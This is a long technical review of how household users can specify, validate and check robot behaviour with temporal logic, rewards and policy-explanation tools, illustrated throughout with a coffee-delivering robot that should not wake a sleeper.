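The simplest check is back-translation, in which software turns the formula back into English and the user compares the result with the request. This can expose a missing clause or a wrong room. It is less good at catching ambiguity, because the English translation may be ambiguous too. A natural back-translation of F d AND ((NOT b) W w) is "bring the coffee, but don't enter the bedroom before the person is awake". The sleeper would approve this at once, since it is almost what they said. A more useful translation would state what happens if the person falls asleep again: "Once you have woken up, the robot may come in, even if you have fallen asleep again."

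Quansah and Bonnah's system produces English explanations using the descriptions of the propositions, and they report that human evaluators found these fluent, accurate and appropriate. But a reader can find an explanation fluent without noticing that the rule is wrong. Siu and colleagues found that people were no better at judging specifications in plain English than in STL, and programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study did worse with comments that left something out.

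A phrase-by-phrase explanation gives the user smaller pieces to check. For the coffee request, it might pair "bring me coffee" with F d, and "don't come in before I'm awake" with (NOT b) W w. The user can then easily see whether the translator has ignored a phrase. But someone who doesn't know what W means can't tell whether the second pair is right. Aruta and colleagues object that checking a translation piece by piece assumes that users already know how formulas fit together.

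Newcomb and Ochoa asked their models for short explanations of this kind and found them particularly helpful for difficult formulas. They also recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, so that developers without training in logic can compare the drawing with the original requirement. Their experiment measured the accuracy and consistency of the formulas but did not test whether either aid would help such developers catch more mistakes.

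Example traces deal with ambiguity more directly. If a translator has two candidate formulas, software can search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. If no such trace exists in either direction, the formulas are equivalent and either will do. Researchers already use Spot to make this comparison when they score translations. So that the user never has to see a formula, the software can present the trace as a story: "You wake at six and fall asleep again. At half past six, the robot comes in with your coffee. Is that all right?" If the user answers "no", only one of the four candidates in the table remains, the rule that keeps the robot out whenever the person is asleep.

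The crowdworkers in Prasad and colleagues' study, who had some background in programming or logic, found the right formula in this way slightly more than half the time, even though it was always among their candidates.

A home system would have to generate the candidates itself, for instance by translating the request several times. This only helps if the translations differ, because the software needs a difference to ask the user about. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate each STL sentence five times and found that when all five translations agreed, they were still wrong 37.5% of the time.

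Finally, software can test for impossible and always-true formulas without involving the user, as it can for drawn requirements. If the household says "never enter the bedroom" and "bring the coffee to my bedside", the combined formula is G (NOT b) AND F (b AND d), which no trace satisfies. In Quansah and Bonnah's experiment, these two tests and the check for well-formed output caught 28% of the errors. The four coffee formulas all pass these checks, so the checks would not catch a confusion between them.

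### Withholding doubtful translations

A translator could also withhold formulas that are likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues built a filter for this that combines two scores. It works with any translator because it needs only the sentence and the resulting formulas.

Two scores help identify formulas that may not match the original English sentence. For the first, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result agrees with the original in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average agreement, so an agreement of 0.9 gives 0.1. For the second, the translator processes the original sentence five times, and software finds the largest group of equivalent formulas. The score is 1 minus that group's share of the five, so a group of three gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The average of the two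 scores is 0.25 in this example, and a higher average means a more suspicious translation.

The filter then needs a threshold above which it withholds a translation. Wang and colleagues set it using sentences whose correct formulas are known. Suppose there are 200 of these, and the household is willing to let 10% of its requests end in a wrong formula. Software picks the highest threshold for which

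(number of wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (200 + 1) ≤ 0.10

which allows up to 19 accepted errors. The extra 1 in each part makes allowance for the new sentence, whose outcome is unknown.

If new requests resemble the 200 sentences, this guarantees that on average at most 10% of all requests lead to an accepted wrong formula. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. In the STL experiment with a 10% limit, the filter accepted about 35% of the translations, so if wrong acceptances reached the limit, almost three in ten accepted formulas would be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of calibration sentences and requests, so an individual household could do worse.

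Sometimes no threshold is usable. GPT-5.2 mistranslated between 50% and 65% of the LTL sentences, and the filter had to withhold every translation to meet the 10% limit. With a translator specially trained for a logic of spatial relations, the filter accepted 89%. This fits with how well the scores separate right translations from wrong ones. A randomly chosen wrong translation gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one about 71% of the time for STL and 92% for the spatial logic, compared with 50% for guessing.

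A household's requests may also be unlike the calibration sentences. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the filter on STL sentences of medium difficulty and then gave it harder ones, accepted errors rose to 12.3% of requests, above the limit. Rejecting sentences unlike those in a reference collection before translating them reduced this to 7.6%.

A translation counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the reference formula. If the calibration data treat "before I'm awake" as referring only to the first waking, the filter will accept that reading with high confidence even when the user meant every sleep. To bound disagreement with users, developers would have to calibrate the filter on formulas that users had confirmed, for instance by answering questions about example mornings. When the filter withholds a translation, the sleeper also has no rule until they rephrase the request or answer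 a question.

### From language straight to rewards

A robot that learns from rewards doesn't strictly need a formula. Software could turn the sentence directly into a reward or a cost, using either a neural network trained to predict which situations the sentence forbids or a language model that writes the reward function as code.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, took the first approach. Crowdworkers wrote over 3,000 constraints, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", for two simulated environments. One neural network uses the constraint to predict which parts of the agent's surroundings are forbidden and how many violations are allowed. For rules that depend on earlier events, it also keeps a memory of the states visited. A second network uses this information to choose actions.

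The researchers trained the agent on one task and then tested it on a new one with differently worded constraints. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. They still describe the benchmark as far from solved.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes a system that infers constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, so users don't have to put them into words. This suits people who find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to describe it, but someone has to supply the examples.

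*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of reward code. Agents were supposed to complete a long task in a particular way, for example by delivering all supplies of one type before switching to another. An ordinary reward function takes only the current state and action as input, and these don't show what the agent delivered last. When GPT-4o wrote such a function for this task, its code often referred to variables that didn't exist.

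Qian and colleagues therefore split the reward in two. One part scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores how the agent carries out the current subtask. GPT-4o wrote several versions of each part. Software discarded code that didn't run, trained agents on the rest and kept those that still completed the task.

Thirty non-experts recruited online gave usable answers, half for a simulated rescue mission and half for a simulated kitchen. Participants read the instructions, watched videos of trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents' behaviour matched the instructions.

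| Instruction | Single reward function | Two-part reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Overall match in the rescue mission | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Chop the ingredients in a given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The ratings were similar for a safety rule about avoiding hazards while carrying supplies, because the state already included whether the agent was carrying anything.

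These are good results from people much like end users, and watching a video is easier than checking a specification by reading it. But the researchers chose the instructions and divided them into the two parts in advance. The videos showed only agents that completed the task, and they can't show what an agent would do on other mornings. Qian and colleagues also compared two kinds of reward with each other, rather than with formulas. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably write better code, but a single reward function still couldn't depend on a past delivery that the state doesn't record.

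For the coffee robot, reward code doesn't restrict users to a small set of operators, and it can express matters of degree, such as "try to be quiet", which LTL can't. But the same ambiguity is harder to notice in reward code. A language model might subtract 5 points when the robot is in the bedroom and the person is not awake, or when the robot is in the bedroom and the person has not woken yet. If the person wakes and then goes back to sleep, only the first version penalizes the robot for being there.

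If the two readings are written as formulas, software can find a morning on which they differ and ask the user about it. No general method does this for arbitrary code. The language model also sets the 5-point penalty, and as with any penalty, whether it is large enough depends on the length of the detour. The two-part reward tracks only one subtask, so it couldn't record whether the person had ever woken unless the state included that information.

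### The safety chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues tested what a formula adds when a language model controls the robot. GPT-4 plans household tasks by proposing one action at a time. Their "safety chip" translates English rules into LTL, combines them into an automaton and checks every proposed action against it. The chip blocks any action that would break a rule. A language model then explains the problem in English, and the planner tries again. This resembles a shield placed after a learning agent, except that the planner also receives an explanation.

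They compared this with simply including the rules in the planner's instructions. One set of tests had rules about the order of visiting rooms, and the other had more varied rules about household objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Each task had one to five rules.

| Method | Room tests: no rule broken | Room tests: task completed | Object tests: no rule broken | Object tests: task completed |
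|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

With the chip, the planner learned of the rules only from error messages when it was about to break one, so the improvement from 56% comes from the chip's checks and explanations. The remaining violations with unchecked formulas came from translation errors, which also stopped the robot from finishing some tasks. On a real robot with up to ten rules, the chip again prevented every violation, while the planner that only had the rules in its instructions never obeyed them all when there were more than five. When the rules contradicted the task, the chip stopped the robot, while the planner without the chip continued and broke them.

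These tests used a 2023 model, and a current one would probably follow written rules much better. The perfect scores also depend on the robot knowing which propositions are true, and they measure whether it obeyed the checked formulas, not whether those formulas were what a household would want. LTL experts wrote the rules and checked the translations. Yang and colleagues left for future work a dialogue system that would let untrained users do this.

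## How users can find out what a trained agent does

Suppose the sleeper has approved the coffee formula, F d AND ((NOT b) W w), and the robot has finished training. The formula specifies what the robot should do, but what it will do depends on its policy, so someone who understands the formula perfectly can still be wrong about how the robot will behave.

### Broken rules and untested rules

The policy may enter the bedroom even though the rule forbids it, for instance because the penalty was too low, and users can't discover this by rereading the formula.

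Even rewarding an agent for satisfying the formula doesn't ensure that it will. Bacchiani (2026) reports this in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, using a published test environment where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a punishable act even when its supervisor was absent. In all 50 training runs, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula ended up satisfying it half the time. Agents also rewarded for progress learned to satisfy it every time, so the formula was achievable.

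A policy can also satisfy the rule in a way nobody intended. Suppose the robot leaves every cup on the hall table and never enters the bedroom. Every run satisfies the formula, even if the robot's behavior doesn't depend on whether the person is awake. The household may still conclude that it has learned to wait until the person is awake. If a vase on the hall table later forces the robot to deliver to the bedside, its perfect record is no evidence that it will wait at the door.

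Bacchiani tests whether the person's waking played any part in a successful run by replacing w in the formula with something impossible. (NOT b) W w then becomes G (NOT b), because the event that would lift the ban on b can never happen. The run {}, {w}, {d, w} still satisfies the changed formula, so the waking made no difference to its success. The run {}, {w}, {b, w}, {b, d, w} violates it, so the waking mattered in that run. If the waking made no difference in 80 of 100 successful runs, the clause gets a "vacuity" score of 0.8.

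In one experiment, agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. If they stepped on an optional "activation" square, they also had to visit a "reset" square later. One eight-move route included both squares and another avoided the activation square, so both satisfied the formula. Bacchiani compared policies that were about equally good at the task and at satisfying the formula. Agents rewarded only for satisfying it had vacuity scores 0.24 higher, on average, than comparable policies, while agents with progress rewards had scores 0.17 lower. The way the same formula was turned into rewards therefore affected how often agents triggered the reset rule.

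In a taxi task, no agent ever triggered the maintenance rule, whatever its rewards. In an office task, agents had to fetch coffee and mail in either order. All the policies satisfied the formula and earned the same reward, but some fetched the coffee first and others the mail, and nobody could have predicted from the formula which order a policy would follow.

Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause and retraining can mislead users about whether the clause influenced the robot. A robot that always uses the hall table does as well as possible under F d AND ((NOT b) W w), and also under F d alone. If the two training runs produce different robots, the difference may be due to chance.

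These experiments used environments small enough for exact calculation, and the scores are meant for professional system reviewers. A household would learn more from a sentence such as "On 80 of 100 mornings, the robot never went near your bedroom, so we don't know if it would have waited."

### Searching for clips with ASQ-IT

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets users search for examples of an agent's behaviour themselves. Software records many runs of the agent in a simulator and labels each step with propositions that a domain expert has chosen. Users then describe the clips they want to see, and the system finds them without needing access to the policy's internal workings.

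In pilot studies, people could type whatever they liked, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague to search for. The final version uses drop-down menus for the start of the clip, its end and a constraint on what happens in between. This structure is a specification pattern, like those in the engineers' catalogue, but for questions instead of requirements. The main example is a simulated motorway, where a user might ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

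With the coffee robot's propositions on the menus, the sleeper could look for the second-sleep problem by choosing

- start: robot outside the bedroom, person awake;
- end: robot in the bedroom;
- constraint: "person awake" changes.

ASQ-IT would turn these choices into the LTLf formula

((NOT b) AND w) AND F (NOT w) AND F G b

On a finite trace, F G b only requires the robot to be in the bedroom at the last step. The software converts the formula into an automaton and searches the recordings in two passes. The forward pass finds where a matching clip ends, and the backward pass finds where it begins. Here is the search on a recording of six steps:

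| Step | Label | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {w} | No match yet | Not read |
| 2 | {w} | No match yet | The clip begins here |
| 3 | {} | No match yet | Continues |
| 4 | {} | No match yet | Continues |
| 5 | {b} | The clip ends here | Starts here |
| 6 | {b, d} | Not read yet | Not read |

The forward pass uses an automaton for F followed by the whole query. This automaton accepts as soon as the steps read so far end in a matching clip, which happens at step 5.

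The backward pass runs the query's own automaton in reverse. At each step, it keeps the set of automaton states from which the steps from that one to step 5 would lead to acceptance. The set starts with only the accepting states. At steps 5, 4 and 3, it doesn't include the automaton's initial state, because a clip can't begin with the person asleep. At step 2 it does, so the search stops and the sleeper sees steps 2 to 5, which show them awake, then dozing off, and then the robot coming in. The software then resumes the forward pass at step 6 to look for more clips.

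Each pass reads a step at most once, so the search time grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Over ten test queries, searching took about 0.2 seconds on average and building the automaton took about 1.2 seconds.

The query also wrongly matches mornings when the person dozes off and wakes again before the robot enters. The person would see this in the clips and could add "person asleep" to the end state. They can fix a mistake in a query by searching again, but they might not notice the same mistake in a specification until the robot is at the bedside.

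### Two studies of ASQ-IT

In the first study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople online and analysed the answers of 38, leaving out two who finished suspiciously fast. Participants trained for about ten minutes, had to pass quizzes, and could try out the system. They then answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each: two on which query would produce a given video, two on which query matched a description, and two on which description matched a query.

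About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the six questions, and accuracy on all six was above the 25% expected from guessing. Around 90% of the errors came from either mixing up whether the agent was behind or in front of another car, or ignoring the constraint. In the coffee query, ignoring the constraint would mean expecting clips in which the person is awake throughout.

In the second study, 13 graduate students who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find a fault that the researchers had planted. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an existing system that selects important moments and shows them as a fixed series of videos.

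All participants first watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their system to check those suggestions. An exact answer earned 3 points, a list of guesses that included the exact trigger earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1. The final answer had to be a single trigger.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
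| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

One student who used ASQ-IT asked for clips of the car in lane 2 above another car, then for clips of it above a car in other lanes. The student then tested whether lane 2 alone was enough. The five students who used HIGHLIGHTS couldn't test their guesses this way. Three of them had the right trigger among their guesses but dropped it for a vaguer one, and all five complained that they lacked control over what they saw.

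How people worked is stronger evidence here than their scores. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about three times in ten. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, and part of its drop comes from the rule that the final answer had to be a single trigger. One of the system's designers sat with every participant, and the students were closer to developers than to end users, as Amitai and colleagues acknowledge.

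### Why people did well here and badly at validation

The first study's task was easier than that of the validation experiments, in which people often approved faulty specifications, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. ASQ-IT's queries are short and all have the same simple shape, unlike the STL specifications. Multiple-choice questions also help, since participants can see the correct query and compare it with the others.

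The more important difference is in what people had to judge. A query searches for an example, and a user can watch a clip to see whether it matches. Validating a specification means considering everything it allows, which the laypeople didn't have to do when they matched queries with clips or descriptions. The graduate students did have to find a problem, but they knew there was one and had seen it twice, an advantage the person in the bedroom wouldn't have.

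### When the search finds nothing

If the sleeper searches for clips of the robot entering during a second sleep and finds none, the robot may still do it sometimes. Suppose the robot enters on one in five mornings with a second sleep, and the recordings include six such mornings. There is about a 26% chance that none of the six shows it entering. If the simulated person never goes back to sleep, the search will find nothing, whatever the robot would do during a second sleep.

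Clips can also make an agent look more capable than it is. One student asked for a difficult manoeuvre, hoping to see the agent fail, and the experimenter had to explain that the system only shows clips that satisfy the query. If a robot spilled the coffee nine times out of ten, a search for clips that start in the kitchen and end with coffee at the bedside would still return only the successful trips. The user would have to search for the failures separately, which would work only if the search menu included "coffee spilled".

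### Describing a policy with a formula

Software can also start from a trained policy and search for a formula that describes it. In *A Framework for understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) group an agent's recorded runs into clusters and use temporal logic formulas to describe its strategies.

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search through formulas of the form "eventually X, and always Y". For each candidate, their software trains new policies and measures how closely one of them matches the actions of the policy being explained, giving more weight to situations where that policy's choice of action is most certain. It then makes small changes to the best formula so far, such as negating a proposition or moving it from "eventually" to "always", and repeats this until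 no change improves the match.

For the robot that always uses the hall table, a search with the propositions d and b should ideally return F d AND G (NOT b). This formula would be useful to the household because it differs from the specification and shows that the robot never enters the bedroom. But the search can't return the coffee formula, since its template has no "until". For a robot that waits for the first waking, the search would return at best the closest formula the template allows.

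Yuasa and colleagues tested the method on a capture-the-flag game and a car-parking task, using policies they had trained from known formulas. This tests whether the search recovers the right formula, but not whether anyone understands it. In a later paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) criticise existing formula explanations as wordy, inconsistent and too loose to be informative. Their new method did better on measures of conciseness, consistency and strictness in three simulated environments. These are sensible goals, but a formula can meet all of them and still leave its reader unable to predict what the robot will do.

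After a household robot is retrained, its users may want to know what has changed. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents software that finds formulas distinguishing desirable learned strategies from undesirable ones. These formulas include how likely each strategy is to do something.

The best evidence that people can use such summaries comes from a study that didn't show them formulas. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes software that summarises how a team of robots divides up its tasks. The software uses recorded runs to work out which tasks came before others, then produces a table of which robot does what and a list of ordering rules. Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these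 summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate flowchart for each robot. They rated the summaries and flowcharts about equally, so they didn't seem to notice how much the summaries had helped.

A second study, with 21 people, tested answers to questions such as "When do the robots do this task?" The software answers by comparing recorded situations in which the robots did the task with those in which they didn't, finding the shortest logical formula that separates them, and turning it into a sentence. The sentence uses "must" for conditions that certainly apply and "may" for uncertain ones. Participants predicted the robots' behavior much better from these sentences than from those of an older method. However, the older method was designed for a single robot and left out the uncertain conditions, so it was a weak baseline.

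The researchers chose the questions in both studies, as they had in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), where they also prepared the explanations in advance so that everyone would see the same ones. Someone at home would have to think of the right question. If the sleeper asked when the robot enters the bedroom, the answer "you must have woken up" would reveal the second-sleep problem only to a reader who noticed that it differs from "you must be awake". The software could give that answer only if its list of conditions included whether the person had ever woken.

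### Testing robot policies against formulas

Several recent tools check a policy's runs against temporal logic formulas and report how often the policy breaks them. The tools work even on policies trained without formulas. Most of the policies tested are large neural networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction.

These tests often show that robots break a rule while completing a task. *STeP* (2026) therefore counts a run as a "safe success" only if the robot completes the task and meets every stated constraint. One existing policy, SmolVLA, did this in 14% of runs, compared with 80% for a system that turned the instructions into STL and monitored them during the run.

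The violation rate alone can be misleading, because a coffee robot that never leaves its charger breaks no rules. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that a policy can get a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. In addition to the violation rate, *MANIGUARD* (2026) records when the first violation happens. The weakest policies broke a rule almost as soon as they touched an object, while in stacking tasks the stronger ones typically got about a quarter of the way through the handling before their first violation.

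Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, describe a tool that calculates STL robustness scores while a policy runs in a simulator. Several results looked quite different once the researchers examined the runs more closely:

- One policy failed 5 of 50 attempts to put two mugs on two plates. All five failures were within 4 millimetres of the threshold, and in each case both mugs were on their plates.
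- Another policy succeeded 47 times at the same task. When the researchers let it continue for one more second, the mugs stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one of the others, the robot picked a mug up again.
- Two policies almost always managed to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. But in 42 of 49 successful runs for one and 47 of 50 for the other, the robot pressed the stove button with more than 140 newtons of force, the limit the researchers had taken from a safety standard for robots that work near people.

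For the stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit then tried a more lenient rule that allowed up to 280 newtons if the force fell below 140 again within half a second. The number of runs with a violation dropped to 15 and 12. A household that only saw "breaks the force rule in 12 of 50 runs" would need to know which rule this was and whether it was the one they cared about.

Someone other than the robot's builder can write the rules. In *ROVER* (2025), an outside regulator writes STL rules, gives the important ones more weight and scores a policy from its recorded runs, without seeing the policy's internal workings. A consumer organisation could test coffee robots in the same way and publish how often each model disturbs a sleeping person, so buyers wouldn't have to write or read any formulas.

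SPECOLA gets exact positions and forces from the simulator, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots, with their delayed and uncertain sensor readings, for future work. In a real flat, the test would depend on the same under-mattress sensor as the robot. If the sensor misreads a restless sleeper as awake, the robot will come in, and the monitor will record that the robot followed the rule.

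## What control a specification gives the user

Control is the ability to change what an agent does, predictably and in time. A change is predictable if it has the effects the user expected and no unexpected ones. It is in time if it takes effect before the behaviour matters again. For example, a user who wants to stop the coffee robot from coming in after they have gone back to sleep needs the change to take effect before the next morning, or within seconds if the robot is already moving towards the door.

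Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, expect formal languages to let people without a machine-learning background give robots complex tasks "simply by writing formulas". For that to amount to control, four things have to be true:

1. The formula matches what the user means.
2. The robot correctly detects which of the formula's propositions are true.
3. The robot satisfies the formula.
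4. The user can revise the formula, and the robot then follows the new version.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. Translators often get the user's meaning wrong, and people often approve faulty rules, but suppose the sleeper has exactly the formula they want.

### Whether the robot knows that the person is awake

Li and colleagues note that nearly all work on deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on a labelling function that someone wrote by hand using the simulator's internal data. Users can ask only for what that function names. If the sleeper also wants the coffee robot to keep away during phone calls, no formula over the function's three propositions can express this, so the sleeper needs an engineer to add a fourth.

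Even when a proposition exists, it can be recorded with the wrong truth value. Suppose the person turns over at the second step and the sensor under the mattress reports that they are awake. The actual sequence in the flat is {}, {}, {}, {b}, {b, d}, but the robot records {}, {w}, {}, {b}, {b, d}. The formula F d AND ((NOT b) W w) holds for the recorded sequence but not for the actual one. One false reading is enough because w only has to be true once. If each minute has an independent 1% chance of a false reading, the chance of at least one in an hour is 45%.

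The stricter rule G (b IMPLIES w) is less fragile. The record will show no violation only if the sensor is wrong at every step the robot spends in the bedroom. The harm a bad sensor does therefore depends partly on the formula, and somebody checking only the sensor or only the formula would miss this.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns the labelling function from examples. People record runs of the robot and label each step with the propositions that are true. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the robot's observations. The robot can then take any reward machine over the same propositions, compute its own rewards from the predicted labels, and train on those rewards without anyone scoring its behaviour.

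To speed up training, the system also learns to estimate how close the robot is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates for longer conditions, taking the larger for OR and the smaller for AND. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the AND rule is too optimistic when two conditions are each easy to meet but can't both be true at once.

They tested the system on a grid of coloured shapes, using 5,000 random runs as examples, and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, using 350 runs they steered by hand. On the three grid tasks that have an end, the agents scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1. The arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no example showed it handling more than one. It did less well, scoring 0.61, when it had to find and lift a green box that might be in a closed drawer.

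One comparison method, which used a network to predict the reward for a whole task directly, failed on the robot arm. Its policies earned high rewards by the network's estimate but almost none by the true labels. An owner who saw only the estimate would have thought the robot was doing the task well. Li and colleagues warn that a formula has the same weakness if the learned labels are wrong, and that attackers could craft inputs that flip a label.

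A hand-written program labelled the examples in these experiments. For the coffee robot, somebody would have to go through recordings of the bedroom and mark when the person was awake.

*RM-VLM* describes a system that avoids most of this work. A language model turns a description of the task into propositions and a reward machine. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then acts as the labelling function by answering questions such as whether a drawer is open. The language step went well, with 114 of 120 generated reward machines equivalent to ones that experts had written. (The robots trained with the experts' versions, so the success rates below don't include errors from this step.)

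The accuracy of the vision step varied. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, the model correctly classified whether a cube was in the drawer in 99% of images, but whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The window was open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been correct more often.

These errors mattered most when the arm had to close the drawer and the window and lock both. Robots trained with the model's labels succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 97% for robots trained with the true labels and the same reward machine. This is good evidence that wrong labels can make a robot fail even when the specification is correct. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same faulty labels, so the damage also depends on the choice of algorithm, which users would never see.

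Even the 53% success rate required allowing for doubtful labels. When the software treated every label as fact, it succeeded on this task only 16% of the time. The full system instead keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sleeper has just woken, and the mattress sensor reports 90% of real wakings but gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After one "awake" reading, the probability that the person is awake is still only about 15%, so a robot that took the reading as fact would be wrong in about 85% of such cases.

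The system also uses knowledge about which labels occur together. In a grid where every object has both a colour and a shape, a report of "red" with no shape is probably false. In an example from the paper, the probability that the robot has already reached a red object is 6% after this report, but 84% after a report of both "red" and "circle".

Using this method at home would require someone to measure how often the sensor is wrong in that bedroom and decide how sure the robot must be before it goes in. *RM-VLM* also works best for visually clear conditions, and it isn't visually clear that a person lying with their eyes closed is awake. The questions could help users because they are in ordinary English. For example, the one about the window specifies that a partly open window doesn't count. A sleeper could probably correct "awake means sitting up or talking" more easily than a line of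 code, but the experiments didn't involve users.

### How often agents satisfy formulas they haven't seen

An agent trained on a single formula has at least practised it. An agent that accepts any formula will face many that it has never practised. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared five agents of this kind, which differ in what they receive about the formula while acting:

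- LTL2Action receives the structure of whatever part of the formula remains to be satisfied.
- GCRL-LTL receives subgoals that a search through the automaton has picked.
- The automaton-embedding agent, from Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, receives a numerical summary of the automaton.
- DeepLTL, from Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, receives a sequence of things to reach and avoid.
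- GenZ-LTL, from Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, receives only the next thing to reach and what to avoid on the way.

The table gives results for finite tasks whose formulas were unlike those in training. In each cell, the first number is the share of runs that satisfied the formula and the second is the share that broke a safety rule.

| Agent | Grid of letters | Robot among coloured zones | Robot arm |
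|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 1%, 23% | 4%, 40% | 0%, 53% |
| GCRL-LTL | 66%, 10% | 63%, 11% | 82%, 17% |
| Automaton embeddings | 79%, 11% | 69%, 15% | 75%, 2% |
| DeepLTL | 70%, 3% | 71%, 13% | 95%, 2% |
| GenZ-LTL | 94%, 0% | 96%, 1% | 100%, 0% |

The two numbers don't add up to 100% because some runs ended before the agent had either finished or broken a rule. In the letter grid, 27% of DeepLTL's runs ended this way, more than ended in a broken rule. In the flat, such a run would leave the user without coffee but would not break the bedroom rule.

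Even a small failure rate makes it likely that a safety rule will eventually be broken. A robot that breaks the bedroom rule on 1% of mornings has a 97% chance of breaking it at least once in a year. If an agent commits no violations in 500 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly two mornings a year. A household that wants the robot never to break the rule therefore needs something like a shield as well.

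Tasks that go on forever are harder. When agents had to keep returning to certain places, or stay in one, while avoiding others, DeepLTL broke the safety rule in 3% to 37% of runs, depending on the task. GCRL-LTL broke it in 18% to 56% of runs, and GenZ-LTL in at most 5%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents treat "avoid". DeepLTL learns from a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for touching something forbidden, so during training it can trade safety against finishing, like a robot with a penalty for entering the bedroom. GenZ-LTL learns a separate estimate of the worst violation still to come, and its training maximises reward subject to keeping this estimate within the safe range wherever possible. This makes it much safer, but it is still a learned policy, and it sometimes fails, as the table shows.

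A user can't easily tell from a formula how reliable the agent will be. In Jackermeier and Abate's tests, DeepLTL satisfied a formula with 11 propositions and many nested operators, whose automaton had 656 states, in 98% of runs. It did comparatively badly on a much shorter formula, which required it to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth, and then go to a seventh. This is difficult because the five letters cover much of a small grid. Similarly, if the sleeper added "and keep off the rugs", which looks harmless, the robot might hardly be able to leave the kitchen.

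### Changing the rule without retraining

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, each new task needs its own training, which took up to 6 hours in the grid and 16 hours for the arm. *RM-VLM* also trains a new policy for each task. A household could leave a robot to retrain overnight, but the robot would follow the old rule until training finished, and anyone comparing three versions of a rule would need several nights.

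DeepLTL trains the agent before the user supplies any formulas. The agent practises random sequences of stages, each with some labels to reach and others to avoid. One sequence might be "get to the kitchen without entering the bedroom, then get to the hall table". Training starts with single stages, then uses sequences of two or three. It produces a policy that takes any such sequence as input, and it also produces an estimate of how well the agent will do on that sequence.

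When a user supplies a formula, the system takes these steps:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton. It uses a type that accepts a run if it keeps returning to accepting states, so endless tasks are possible too.
2. A search finds the paths from the automaton's current state to an accepting state that it can keep revisiting.
3. Each path becomes a sequence of stages. The labels that move the automaton along the path are the ones to reach, and labels that would take it elsewhere are the ones to avoid.
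4. The agent picks the sequence with the highest estimated value and follows it until the automaton changes state. It then chooses again from the new state.

With the original coffee formula, one path goes directly from "nothing yet" to "delivered only", which means the robot leaves the cup on the hall table while the person sleeps. Another goes through "awake only", which means the robot waits for the person to wake and then delivers the coffee to either place. On the first path, the labels to avoid include entering the bedroom too soon and the person waking up, because both take the automaton off the path.

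Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every such label was too restrictive, so their software keeps only the labels that would lower the agent's estimated value by at least a set threshold. Entering early should stay on the list because it ruins the run, while waking should drop off because the robot can still deliver the coffee. But the threshold now determines which labels stay, and Guo and colleagues point out that the right value may vary from one formula to the next.

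If the sleeper replaces the second half of the formula with G (b IMPLIES w), "in the bedroom with the person asleep" becomes a label to avoid at every stage of the new automaton. The change takes effect as soon as the software has built the automaton, without further training.

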